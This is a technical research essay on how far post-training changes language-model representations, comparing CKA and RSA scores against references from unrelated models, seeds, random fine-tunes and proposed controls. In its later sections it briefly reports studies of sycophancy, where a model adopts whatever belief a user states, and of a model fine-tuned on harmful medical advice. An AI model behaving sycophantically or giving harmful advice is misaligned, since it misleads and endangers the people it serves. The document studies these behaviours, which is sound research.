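Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) introduced the 3B model as one of two lightweight, text-only models for phones and other small devices. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.2 brings tiny models to mobile devices* reports that Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights. NVIDIA's *Model Information* adds that Meta then used knowledge distillation to recover performance, training the pruned models to reproduce the output probabilities of the larger Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It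 also describes the post-training recipe as similar to Llama 3.1's.

The pair therefore does not belong in a reference for models that share no ancestor. Excluding it leaves nine pairs with a mean of about 0.825 and slightly reduces the relative changes, to 47% for Llama 3.2 and just under 9% for Mistral.

The two Llama base models are more useful as a second kind of reference, for a large and known modification. Their correlation of 0.910 reflects pruning, distillation and further pretraining of the 8B model. Llama 3.2 Instruct correlates with its own base model at 0.918. Measured by how far each correlation falls below 1, post-training changed the emotion geometry 91% as much as cutting the 8B model to less than half its size and retraining it. Llama 3.2 Instruct is also no closer to its base model than to Llama 3.1 Instruct (0.919). The difference of 0.001 is far too small to rank the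 two, but such similar correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training left this model unchanged.

A correlation of about 0.92 is compatible with removing most of a model's parameters, so it does not show that the network changed little. This holds even if both changes were small for the 21 emotion concepts, as they may have been, since pruning aims to preserve what the larger model learned.

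### Gemma's score of 0.19

The base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 1B correlate at only 0.190, although one comes from the other. The instruct version is much closer to the unrelated mature instruct models, with which it correlates at 0.53 to 0.63. Jeong suggests that the base model had not yet organised emotion concepts and that post-training did most of the organising, but presents this as a hypothesis based on one model.

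A numerical fault could also explain the score. Gemma's base model produced invalid numbers from about layer 12 onwards in fp16, the 16-bit format Jeong used for every model. The emotion vectors come from layer 9, where the numbers were still valid but may already have lost precision. Between 8,192 and 16,384, fp16 can represent only multiples of 8. If some coordinates are that large for every text, rounding could distort the much smaller differences between emotions. Jeong leaves the question open and recommends repeating the extraction in bf16 or 32-bit precision.

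Jeong attributes the base model's low correlations to its extreme anisotropy of 0.997. This explanation is doubtful on its own, because the procedure subtracts the average emotion vector before computing cosines, and the instruct version still correlates fairly well with other families despite an anisotropy of 0.982. The two Gemma versions were also read at different layers, 9 and 15. Until somebody compares them at matching layers and in higher precision, 0.190 is poor evidence about post-training in either direction.

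### The same weights can score lower than different families

A second experiment in Jeong's study shows why the observed score and the reference must come from the same procedure. The models in the main analysis read passages written for them, but in this experiment the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories about each emotion, and Jeong took activations from the middle of the generated text. An earlier study had done this with the weights rounded to 8 bits, and Jeong repeated it at 16 bits with the other settings unchanged.

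The RDMs from the two precisions correlated at 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama 3.1. Rounding a model's weights thus produced lower correlations than replacing the model with one from another family did in the main analysis. The rounding may have had little direct effect on how the models represent emotions. The two versions were probably processing different text, since a slight change in output probabilities can alter one word of a story and then everything that follows.

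The sample of texts was also small. Jeong collected 50 stories per emotion, ten from each of five templates, but the models always generated the most probable next token. Ten runs of the same template should therefore produce identical stories, leaving five distinct ones per emotion.

Changing eight other details of the story procedure, such as the prompts, layer and token position, lowered the correlation to 0.02 for Mistral and 0.03 for Llama 3.1. A relative change calculated from scores produced by different procedures is meaningless. For example, combining Mistral's base-instruct score of 0.985 from the reading procedure with the reference score of 0.215 from the story procedure gives a relative change of 2%.

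### How alike are two seeds?

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, measured what Jeong's study lacks, though in much smaller models. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small (12 layers, called blocks, of 768 coordinates), using five seeds for each of five kinds of training text: simple English stories, Python, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly and into machine code. All the models shared a tokenizer and a training recipe. Parra compared them with linear CKA on English sentences from a brain-imaging study.

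| Training text | Mean CKA between seeds, blocks 4 to 11 |
|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

Suppose one of these models were trained further, and the new checkpoint had a similarity score of 0.95 with the original on the same sentences. The relative change would be 50% for a model trained on English stories but 16% for one trained on assembly. Agreement between seeds therefore has to be measured for the kind of model in question.

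The untrained networks scored 0.67, although this figure comes from a single pair. Small-sample bias explains only part of this score. With 243 sentences and the participation ratios Parra reports for random weights (83 in the first block and 62 in the last), shuffled pairs would average about 0.26 to 0.34. The rest probably comes from overlap between the inputs, because each sentence followed the earlier sentences of its passage, so neighbouring inputs shared much of their text.

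Two groups of seeds can also have similar agreement scores even when those scores reflect very different amounts of structure. The machine-code models had a participation ratio of two or three, compared with up to about 26 for the English models. Their agreement of 0.86 mostly reflects about three directions, so it provides little evidence about whether the seeds agree on finer structure. A seed reference therefore needs to be reported with the participation ratio, just as a base-instruct score does.

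Changing the training text lowered the scores further. Models trained on C scored 0.62 with models trained on assembly versions of the same programs. Python and C models scored 0.50, and Python and machine-code models scored 0.23. This supports treating another family as a more lenient baseline than another seed, although two families of general-purpose language models probably share more training text than the Python and machine-code models do. The test sentences were in English, which made up very little of the code models' training text. One of the five seeds for each corpus used slightly different text preparation, which had a small effect on the scores between seeds.

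Models trained from different seeds can be much less similar than this. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained tiny transformers on an artificial language with a Python-like grammar, using 30 seeds, and therefore 435 pairs, for each setting. Linear CKA averaged about 0.25 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and 0.47 to 0.54 in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. When two-layer models spent the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on one part of the grammar, the average in their attention layers rose from 0.249 to 0.303. The baseline similarity between seeds can therefore change with training order, even when the architecture and the full grammar stay the same.

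These scores describe small models and separate components, so they cannot serve as references for an 8-billion-parameter model. They show, however, that a base-instruct score of 0.98 can be far above what separately trained models reach. When it is, the instruct model has kept much that was specific to its base model. By contrast, *PRISM*'s score of 0.41 between the base and mid-trained versions of Nemotron-H is lower than any of Parra's scores between seeds, although this comparison is rough because the models, texts and training differ.

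### Fourteen models on reasoning problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares 14 instruct models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It reports linear CKA at the last token of each problem for all 91 pairs of models. Ten of these pairs are from the same family, such as those among the four sizes of Qwen 2.5, so averages over all pairs include some within-family comparisons.

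Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.864. Small-sample bias could have contributed to the higher average. With 800 inputs, noise spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates would give a CKA of 0.84. But the overlap of five nearest neighbours, which width does not inflate, was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435), so untrained networks do keep much of the similarity among the inputs.

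Usama and Chang conclude that a substantial part of the similarity between trained models comes from architecture rather than learning. Their scores cannot establish this. CKA was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after, but training may have replaced the initial similarity with a different one, and the scores do not measure how much of the original remains. The result does show that an untrained reference can score higher than a trained one, so a base-instruct score of 0.86 on these problems would not prove that the models share anything they learned.

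The reference score also varies widely within the study. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Yet a separate analysis gives 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. For a base-instruct score of 0.98, the relative change would be 36% with 0.944 as the reference and 3% with 0.274, so the choice of between-family score from this study could greatly change the conclusion.

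The embedding layer's score of 0.000 is not a useful lower reference either. The paper attributes it to the models' different vocabularies, but a likelier reason is that every prompt ended with the same token. All 800 embeddings would then be identical, and centring would reduce them to zero.

Models from different families can have highly similar representations even on problems they answer differently. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Usama and Chang conclude that agreement on answers does not cause the high similarity. However, the two averages come from different sets of problems. Models disagree more on hard problems, which had higher CKA overall (0.897 against 0.830 for easy ones), although the order was reversed in maths. The comparison therefore does not show that disagreement makes representations more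 alike.

### The reference depends on the inputs too

*From Associations to Activations* illustrates how much the prompt can change a baseline taken from other model families. For 5,000 nouns, it compares the similarity matrix of each of eight instruct models with the average matrix of the other seven. The mean correlation was 0.79 to 0.80 when the nouns appeared in fixed prompts, such as a question about the word's meaning, but 0.57 when each noun's activations were averaged over 50 natural sentences.

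An observed score of 0.95 would mean a relative change of about 25% with the fixed prompts and 12% with the natural sentences. These numbers are only illustrations, because averaging seven models removes some of each model's peculiarities and will usually give a higher correlation than a single unrelated model would. The study also averaged over all layers, which may lower the correlation.

Neighbour overlap varies even more between kinds of input. In the same study, a model shared 51% of each noun's five nearest neighbours with the average of the others. Chan and colleagues found that tokens in a chain-of-thought solution kept only about a tenth of their five nearest neighbours after supervised fine-tuning. Unrelated models therefore had higher overlap on nouns than related checkpoints had on solutions, but this does not mean that the unrelated models were more alike. Thousands of tokens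 in similar solutions may be almost equally close to one another, so a slight shift can change which are nearest, while "dog" and "cat" are likely to be neighbours in any model of English.

### High similarity as evidence of descent

References from unrelated models also make it possible to ask whether one model descends from another. A high score is evidence of descent to the extent that related models reach it more often than unrelated ones:

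$$\text{strength of evidence}=\frac{P(\text{score this high}\mid\text{common descent})}{P(\text{score this high}\mid\text{no common descent})}$$

In Jeong's data, a cut-off of 0.919 would correctly identify four of the six base-instruct pairs, missing Gemma and, by 0.001, Llama 3.2. None of the nine instruct pairs without a known common ancestor reaches the cut-off. Even if those nine pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28% (95% upper confidence bound). The uncertainty is larger than that because the pairs are drawn from only five models and so are not independent.

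The Llama pair is an encouraging example of the method. Jeong chose the two models in advance as members of one family, to test whether emotion geometry follows lineage, and they scored highest of the ten pairs. Gemma shows that a low score does not rule out descent when training or numerical errors have changed the representation enough. *AttnDiff*, which uses CKA to identify descendants from their attention patterns, also needs unrelated models for comparison. Its scores of 0.9856 and above for descendants of Llama-2-7B are persuasive only if models from other families score clearly lower on the same sentences.

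CKA and RSA also ignore the order of the columns, which is one of the best signs of descent because an instruct model inherits it from its base model, while models trained from different seeds would not be expected to share it. Comparing activations or weights column by column can therefore separate related from unrelated models more sharply than a measure that ignores the order. However, someone could disguise a copied model by reordering its columns and changing the weights to match, which would leave its outputs the same. This would defeat a column-by-column comparison but would not affect CKA or RSA.

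Llama 3.2 3B inherited weights from Llama 3.1 8B through pruning and also learned from its outputs through distillation. Neither kind of measure fully distinguishes these two forms of descent. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs would have only the second. The correlation of 0.910 between the two base models could come from either pruning or distillation, and separating their effects would require a model of the same size that Meta had distilled without pruning.

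## Comparison with random fine-tunes and repeated runs

The most direct way to test the claim that post-training changed a model only a little is to compare the size of that change with the change produced by other training from the same base model. A random fine-tune starts from the same base model as the instruct model and can train for the same number of steps, so the two differ mainly in their training data.

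Separately trained models are a much more lenient reference than random fine-tunes because they never shared the base model's weights. Suppose the base and instruct versions of a model have a CKA of 0.98, which is 0.02 below perfect similarity. If two unrelated seeds score 0.80, the relative change is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, which seems small. If the base model and a random fine-tune score 0.985, the relative change is 0.02/0.015, or 133%, so post-training rearranged the representations of the inputs more than the random fine-tune did.

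### Five controls, from weakest to strictest

The weakest control is to run the same checkpoint twice, changing only details that should not matter, such as the batch size or the software library. The amount by which the similarity score falls below 1 is the measurement floor. In Jeong's study, this was 0.00001, too small to matter. The floor could matter more for *PRISM*, whose scores between checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning reach 0.9999. If two runs of one checkpoint also scored 0.9999, CKA would not have detected the training.

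Adding random noise to the base model's weights tests how much a weight change of a given size affects the similarity score when no training data shaped it. A researcher measures the Frobenius norm δ of the change that post-training made to each weight matrix, then adds random noise with the same norm to that matrix in the base model. If the matrix multiplies an input x with d coordinates, the noise changes the output by about δ‖x‖/√d, but an update concentrated on the direction of x changes it by δ‖x‖, which is 64 times as much for d = 4,096. Training builds its updates from the inputs it processes, so post-training will usually lower the score more than noise does, and a larger drop shows only that the update was not random.

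The noisy copy should also stay in 32-bit precision. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so rounding to bfloat16 would erase most of a change as small as the 0.03% that *PRISM* found for reinforcement learning.

Training on unrelated data is a stricter control because both checkpoints then result from real training updates. The data can be ordinary text, which continues pretraining, or the post-training data with the answers shuffled between prompts. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary and the chat format but removes the link between question and answer.

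Rerunning the post-training recipe with another seed tests how much of the change is repeatable. The researcher compares the two resulting instruct models with each other and with the base model.

The strictest control is a copy of the base model trained on a different task, such as translation, for the same number of steps. Because both checkpoints learn a coherent task, the comparison depends on what they learned and not on whether the training data made sense.

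| Control | Base-instruct score is higher than the control's | About equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, run twice | No detectable change | No detectable change | A change larger than measurement error |
| Weight noise of the same size | Training mostly changed directions that these texts do not use | The size of the weight change could explain the score | Training affected these texts more than noise would, as expected |
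| Ordinary text or shuffled answers | Post-training changed the arrangement less than unrelated training | Other training of this length has a similar effect | Post-training changed it more than unrelated training |
| Same recipe, another seed | Less than half of the change is common to both runs | About half is common | More than half is common |
| Different task, same number of steps | Post-training changed the arrangement less than learning the other task | Both had a similar effect | Post-training changed it more |

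### How much of the change do repeated runs share?

Two runs of the same recipe could each have a CKA of 0.95 with the base model for very different reasons. They might have made the same change, or each might have drifted in its own direction. The score between the two runs distinguishes these cases. If both runs are equally far from the base model,

$$\text{shared change}=1-\frac{1-s_{\text{runs}}}{2(1-s_{\text{base}})}$$

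where s_base is the score of each run with the base model and s_runs is the score between the runs. The formula follows from CKA being a cosine, and it gives the cosine between the two runs' changes. The result is 1 if both runs made the same change, and close to 0 if their changes were small and unrelated. With s_base at 0.95, a score of 0.99 between the runs gives a shared change of 0.9, but a score of 0.91 gives only 0.1.

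If the runs drifted from the base model in completely unrelated ways, they would therefore be about twice as far from each other as from the base model, measured by one minus the similarity score. Unrelated drift alone would produce a relative change of about 50% against a repeated run, so a value of 50% does not show that post-training changed little.

Researchers should use debiased CKA for this calculation, because ordinary CKA would count independent noise in the two runs as a shared change.

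In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve language tasks, with up to 10,000 steps per task, and compared the activations of the token that feeds the classifier. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers no longer resembled any layer of the original model, but they did resemble the later layers of a second model fine-tuned on the same task with different random choices.

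Part of this agreement may come from the labels. If two models both map the inputs of a two-class task into two tight clusters, their CKA will be close to 1 even if their representations have nothing else in common. A chat model learns far more than one label per text, so its representations might be less similar across repeated runs.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that the reuse of pretrained features is an important factor in transfer learning. Such reuse would help explain why fine-tunes from the same checkpoint resemble each other more than models trained from scratch do.

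### Robot models fine-tuned on different tasks

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. Each version was fine-tuned on a different suite of simulated tasks. The researchers averaged each version's activations over 30 images and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for all six pairs. It ranged from 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and from 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31, the last layer.

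They also compared OpenVLA-OFT with the base OpenVLA model on 50 images per suite. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 across layers 16 to 28, and was 0.917 to 0.938 at layer 31. At this last layer, the fine-tuned versions were 20 to 24 degrees from the base model, compared with 7 to 13 degrees from one another.

Putting these cosines into the formula for repeated runs gives a shared change of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. This is approximate because the two comparisons used different numbers of images, but it agrees with Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of task suite mattered less than a change all the OFT versions shared. Base OpenVLA produces movements as discrete tokens, while the OFT versions produce continuous values.

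Learning to answer in a chat format could affect language models in a similar shared way, whatever the answers contain. A random fine-tune on plain web text would not include that effect, but one on translation examples in the same chat format would.

CKA does not depend on the average activations, so these cosines between averages do not show whether the models arranged the images differently. A cosine of 0.998 also does not show how much the activations for individual images changed.

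### Noisy labels and unstable repeats

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used CKA to compare repeated fine-tunes of a language model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Some training sets were clean, and others contained typing errors, grammatical errors or wrong answers in 20%, 30% or 40% of examples.

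Models fine-tuned on clean data with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890. The CKA between clean and noisy models was 0.11 to 0.42 in the conditions the paper compares with this baseline. Measured by one minus CKA, noise made at least five to eight times as much difference as the seed. A researcher could not have known from the score of 0.42 alone how much of the difference came from ordinary variation between runs.

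Repeated runs on clean data are the wrong baseline for noisy training if noise makes training less stable. One example is Llama-2 on sentiment classification, where researchers repeated the training with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Seed | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy with 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

One noisy model performed as well as cleanly trained models, while another did worse than guessing between the two labels. Two noisy models might therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from a clean one. The paper does not report CKA between the noisy runs, which would test this, so the low scores show that noisy training changed the representation, but not that it changed every run in the same way.

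The same instability would make shuffled answers a risky control for post-training. If some runs collapse, their low similarity to the base model will make the changes from post-training look small by comparison. Milder changes to the data are safer. For example, adding typing errors to the reviews left Llama-2's accuracy within 0.3 points of its accuracy after clean training.

For GPT-2, the researchers flipped the labels of especially influential examples rather than a random 40%. This lowered accuracy to 75.5%, while random flips lowered it only to 82.3%.

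### Late layers change most in almost any fine-tune

Billa measured how the effect of fine-tuning varies with depth in 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main analysis includes 226 training runs, and 14 more runs used larger models. For each run, Billa averaged the activations over the tokens of 290 texts and compared the model before and after training at seven depths, using Procrustes distance and linear CKA. By both measures, the change increased towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs with standard training.

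Low CKA in the late layers appeared even when Billa trained four decoder models further on next-token prediction, which is close to the ordinary-text control, so it does not distinguish post-training. The Procrustes change still grew with depth, at 31% to 69% of the rate for SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of one sentence. How sharply the change concentrates also depends on the model, as the final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. A random fine-tune should therefore start from the same base model, not just one of similar size.

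The late layers might change the most just because training gives them larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights moved by the same fraction, 0.1%. Change still grew towards the output in 10 of 12 cases in smaller models that run attention and the MLP one after the other, but it clearly did so in only two of eight cases in models that run them in parallel. Larger updates explain only part of the pattern.

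Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the value of a random fine-tune, which they call a placebo, in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on harmful medical advice and, for the placebo, trained the same model on correct advice with identical settings. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of urgent cases, the harmful model in 10.8% and the placebo in 36.6%. The placebo's increase was not statistically significant, so the harmful model's drop came from the content of the advice, not from fine-tuning in general.

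They did not report the placebo's CKA. Between the original and harmful models, CKA fell mainly in the last three layers, and the pattern was almost identical across three seeds (correlation 0.99). Given Billa's results, the placebo may well have changed the same layers. Repeating the harmful training cannot rule this out, because every repeat would include the general effect of fine-tuning.

A second experiment shows how a missing placebo can lead to a wrong conclusion. Ciaperoni and colleagues added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The clause significantly increased urgent-care recommendations from the original model, but not from a version trained on harmful advice. It also had no significant effect on a placebo trained on creative writing, and the two fine-tuned models' responses to it did not clearly differ. Without the placebo,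 the harmful training would have seemed to make the model ignore the warning. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend comparing such findings with null distributions over pairs of checkpoints, which would extend the same logic to CKA.

### When CKA ranks runs well

Differences in CKA can be very informative across many runs from one starting model. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tested this on CLIP, which can classify images from category names without training on those categories. Fine-tuning on a narrow task often damages this zero-shot ability.

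The main experiment includes 48 runs on satellite images (EuroSAT) or photographs of pets, with four learning rates and three seeds per setting. Half of the runs updated all the image encoder's weights. The others used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights fixed. Xia measured CKA with the original model on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task, averaged over 12 layers. The outcome was the share of its zero-shot accuracy that the model retained on CIFAR-100, a separate image benchmark.

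CKA and retained accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.960 at the end of training. CKA after the first of six epochs had a correlation of 0.959 with final retention. Testing the model directly on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after that epoch predicted final retention only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.967, and CKA needed no labels. On 48 further runs with textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB), the correlation for CKA was 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch.

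The next table gives averages for the learning rate that had the best validation accuracy in each setting.

| New task | Training method | CKA with original model | Zero-shot accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | All weights | 0.676 | 21.8% |
| Traffic signs | All weights | 0.711 | 7.0% |
| Textures | All weights | 0.743 | 21.4% |
| Satellite images | All weights | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 0.876 | 67.2% |
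| Satellite images | LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Textures | LoRA | 0.945 | 85.0% |

These CKA scores vary widely instead of clustering near 1, and retained ability varies just as widely. However, retained ability cannot be calculated from CKA alone. The texture model with LoRA has a slightly higher CKA than the pet model but lost much more of its zero-shot accuracy.

CKA was not clearly better than simpler measures of how much a run had changed the model. The change in the model's output vectors had a rank correlation of −0.919 with retention, and the size of the weight change had one of about −0.84. The runs came from only 16 settings, too few to separate these measures from CKA statistically. On the texture and traffic-sign runs, all three predicted retention about equally well after one epoch. Much of CKA's ability to predict retention may therefore come from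 the learning rate, since higher rates generally produced both larger changes and more forgetting.

Xia also found that a high rank correlation does not guarantee a good choice among the most accurate runs. For satellite images, choosing among these runs by CKA gave a model that retained 50.1% of its zero-shot accuracy. A random choice would have averaged 41.2%, and choosing by the change in output vectors gave 56.9%.

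Phang and colleagues' results support CKA in a different way. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, high similarity among the late layers suggested that some of them were unnecessary. Removing the top four layers of a RoBERTa model for reviews lowered its accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%, with no further training. ELECTRA's late layers were much less similar, and removing even a few sharply reduced its performance.

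### What counts as an equal amount of training?

Matching the total weight change is not enough to make two fine-tunes comparable, because the location of the change can matter more than its size. In Xia's experiments, training only CLIP's last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole encoder at a lower one, but the first model retained 83.8% of its zero-shot accuracy and the second only 22.3%.

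Matching the number of steps and the learning rate comes closer to showing what the same amount of training would otherwise have done. But data that the model already predicts well may produce smaller updates, so the weights can move by different amounts. A researcher can check the effect of this difference by rescaling the control's weight change in each layer to match the size of the change from post-training. Matching on accuracy, as *RL's Razor* did for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, works only if both models learn the same task.

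Neither Jeong's study nor *PRISM* compares a base-instruct pair with a baseline from matched weight noise, unrelated training data, a repeat of post-training or a different task. The closest thing to a control is Jeong's measurement floor for one instruct model. Other studies may have run these controls, but neither Jeong nor *PRISM* uses them to support its conclusions.

### A proposed experiment on one open model

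The experiment needs an open base model whose developers have also released the post-training data and code. A model with one to three billion parameters would keep the compute for repeated training manageable. SmolLM2 1.7B is a suitable size, and the results could be compared with Jeong's base-instruct score of 0.922.

1. **Checkpoints.** Run the post-training recipe from the base model with five seeds. Then train five checkpoints on ordinary text, five on the post-training prompts with shuffled answers, and five on translation in the same chat format. Add five copies of the base model with matched weight noise, and extract the base model's activations twice.
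2. **Matching.** Use the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every trained checkpoint, and the same number of tokens that contribute to the loss. Repeat the analysis after rescaling each control's weight change to match post-training layer by layer.
3. **Inputs.** Collect 1,000 web pages, 1,000 maths problems, 1,000 chat requests and 1,000 responses written by the different checkpoints. Give every checkpoint exactly the same tokens. For each kind of text, calculate debiased CKA with the base model at every layer and keep the lowest score.
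4. **Decision rule.** Convert each score to an angle. Conclude that post-training changed little, relative to one control and one kind of text, only if its largest angle across the five seeds is less than half of the control's smallest angle.

The rule uses angles because halving the angle reduces the drop in CKA to about a quarter. The factor of one half is a judgement about what "little" means, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the scores. If the five post-training angles had the same distribution as the halved control angles, the probability that all five would fall below every halved control angle would be 1/252. Three trained controls and four kinds of text give 12 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false conclusion would be at most 12/252, or about 5%.

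The developer's own instruct model should score within the range of the five repeats. If it does not, the repeats probably do not fully reproduce the original recipe, and the result applies only to the reproduced version. The researcher can also compare the ten possible pairs of repeated instruct models to estimate how much of the change is shared.

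## Small differences that carry behaviour

Post-training can change a model's activations less than any control does and still alter the model's behaviour. CKA weights each direction in activation space by its variance across inputs, but later layers can strongly amplify a low-variance direction or be insensitive to a high-variance one.

### How a later layer amplifies a small difference

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Suppose y is the logit of a word that begins a refusal minus the logit of a word that begins an answer, and suppose y depends linearly on the activations at some layer. If zᵢ is an input's position along principal component i, and λᵢ is the variance along that component, then

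$$y=\sum_i g_i z_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)=\sum_i g_i^2\lambda_i$$

The readout gain gᵢ is how much y changes when the activation moves one unit along component i. The CKA formula does not include these gains.

In the earlier example, one component accounts for half of a layer's variance and fifty others account for 1% each. Suppose the large component has a gain of 1, one of the small components has a gain of 10, and the rest have a gain of 0. The large component contributes 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 to the variance of y, and the small one contributes 0.01 × 10² = 1. Two-thirds of the variance of y therefore comes from a component with 1% of the layer's variance. If training deleted that component, CKA would still be 0.9998.

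The design of a language model does not keep gain in proportion to variance. In most current models, each block rescales the activation vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before using it, so training can enlarge a small coordinate and shrink a large one. Noise limits how high the gain can usefully be in practice, because gain amplifies the noise along a direction as well as the signal.

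Training can also change the gain a layer applies to a direction without changing the activations that enter the layer. If post-training only halves the weights that layer 20 applies to one direction of its input, the activations entering layer 20 stay the same. CKA between the checkpoints is exactly 1 at that point, and the change appears only in later activations.

### Gains measured before and after post-training

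Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, estimated gains for two unwanted behaviours in 23 models. One was repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and the other was sycophancy, in which it adopts whatever belief the user has stated. For each model and behaviour, they selected a few dozen MLP units whose activity predicted the behaviour, and found the main directions along which that activity varied. They then describe the behaviour with a local approximation:

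$$p(\text{behaviour}\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\beta^\top[z(x)+\tau]\right),\qquad z(x)=U^\top\phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is the standardised activity of the selected units, U holds the directions, z(x) is the input's position along them, τ shifts the threshold, β holds the gains, and σ turns the result into a probability. Post-training can therefore change a behaviour by moving the directions, moving the inputs along them, or changing how later layers use them.

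They estimated the gain by altering the activity with varying strength and measuring how quickly the log-odds of the behaviour changed with that strength. The next table shows four of the ten base-instruct pairs.

| Model | Repetition, base | Repetition, instruct | Sycophancy, base | Sycophancy, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
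| Mistral Nemo | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The gain for repetition changed by a factor of about two or more in five of the ten pairs, and the gain for sycophancy did so in four. These changes included both increases and decreases. The values are tentative because the table has no error bars and several gains are close to zero. Wang and colleagues also fitted the directions separately in each model, so a different gain may partly reflect different directions.

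In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. The overlap between the directions before and after training, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.939 for DPO and 0.745 for supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

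The behaviour scores weaken this conclusion. DPO preserved the directions better, but it barely separated the behaviour of the two models it trained. On the study's two measures of sycophancy, the model trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and 0.474, and the one trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.342 and 0.436. With supervised fine-tuning, the more sycophantic model scored 0.886 and 0.646, and the less sycophantic one scored 0.442 and 0.330. A fair comparison would match the two methods on how much the behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues caution that their estimates of gain depend on the condition and the estimator.

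Refusal is the best-known case of a narrow direction having a large effect. A 2024 study found that refusal depends on a single direction in activation space.

### Identical activations, unrelated updates

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related limit on what activations can reveal about how training would update a model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weights is the product of a, the activation vector that enters the layer, and e, the error (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). Training changes the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient.

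The Fisher matrix F of a task is the average of ggᵀ over examples, where g is the gradient written as one long vector. Fisher alignment is the cosine between the Fisher matrices of two tasks i and j:

$$A(i,j)=\frac{\langle F_i,F_j\rangle}{\|F_i\|\,\|F_j\|},\qquad \langle F_i,F_j\rangle=\mathbb{E}\left[(a^\top a')^2\,(e^\top e')^2\right]$$

where a and e come from an example of task i, and a′ and e′ from an example of task j. Activations supply only one of the two factors in the average.

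The proof uses two tasks that share a frozen model and the same texts but have no labels in common. The labels might be "good" and "bad" in the first task, and "medicine" and "cooking" in the second. For each task, the model assigns probability only to that task's labels, so errors in the first task are zero for "medicine" and "cooking", and errors in the second are zero for "good" and "bad". Every product eᵀe′ is therefore 0, and so is the Fisher alignment. But the activations are identical, so CKA is 1, as it would be if a task were compared with itself. This means no formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment, and the same is true of RSA and any other measure that uses only activations.

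The exact value of 0 depends on these assumptions. If the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, the errors of the two tasks would usually overlap. The theorem covers only the output layer and requires both tasks to use the same set of output coordinates. In one image model, CKA correlated at 0.43 with Fisher alignment across pairs of tasks, and Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative.

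An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows the same problem without the restricted labels. The aim was to predict which of several source tasks would best prepare the model for a target task. When the tasks shared the same prompts and differed only in their label words, the activations were identical, and choosing by activations found the best source 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Choosing by an estimate of Fisher alignment found it 66.7% of the time. When the tasks came from naturally different kinds of text, choosing by activations was competitive.

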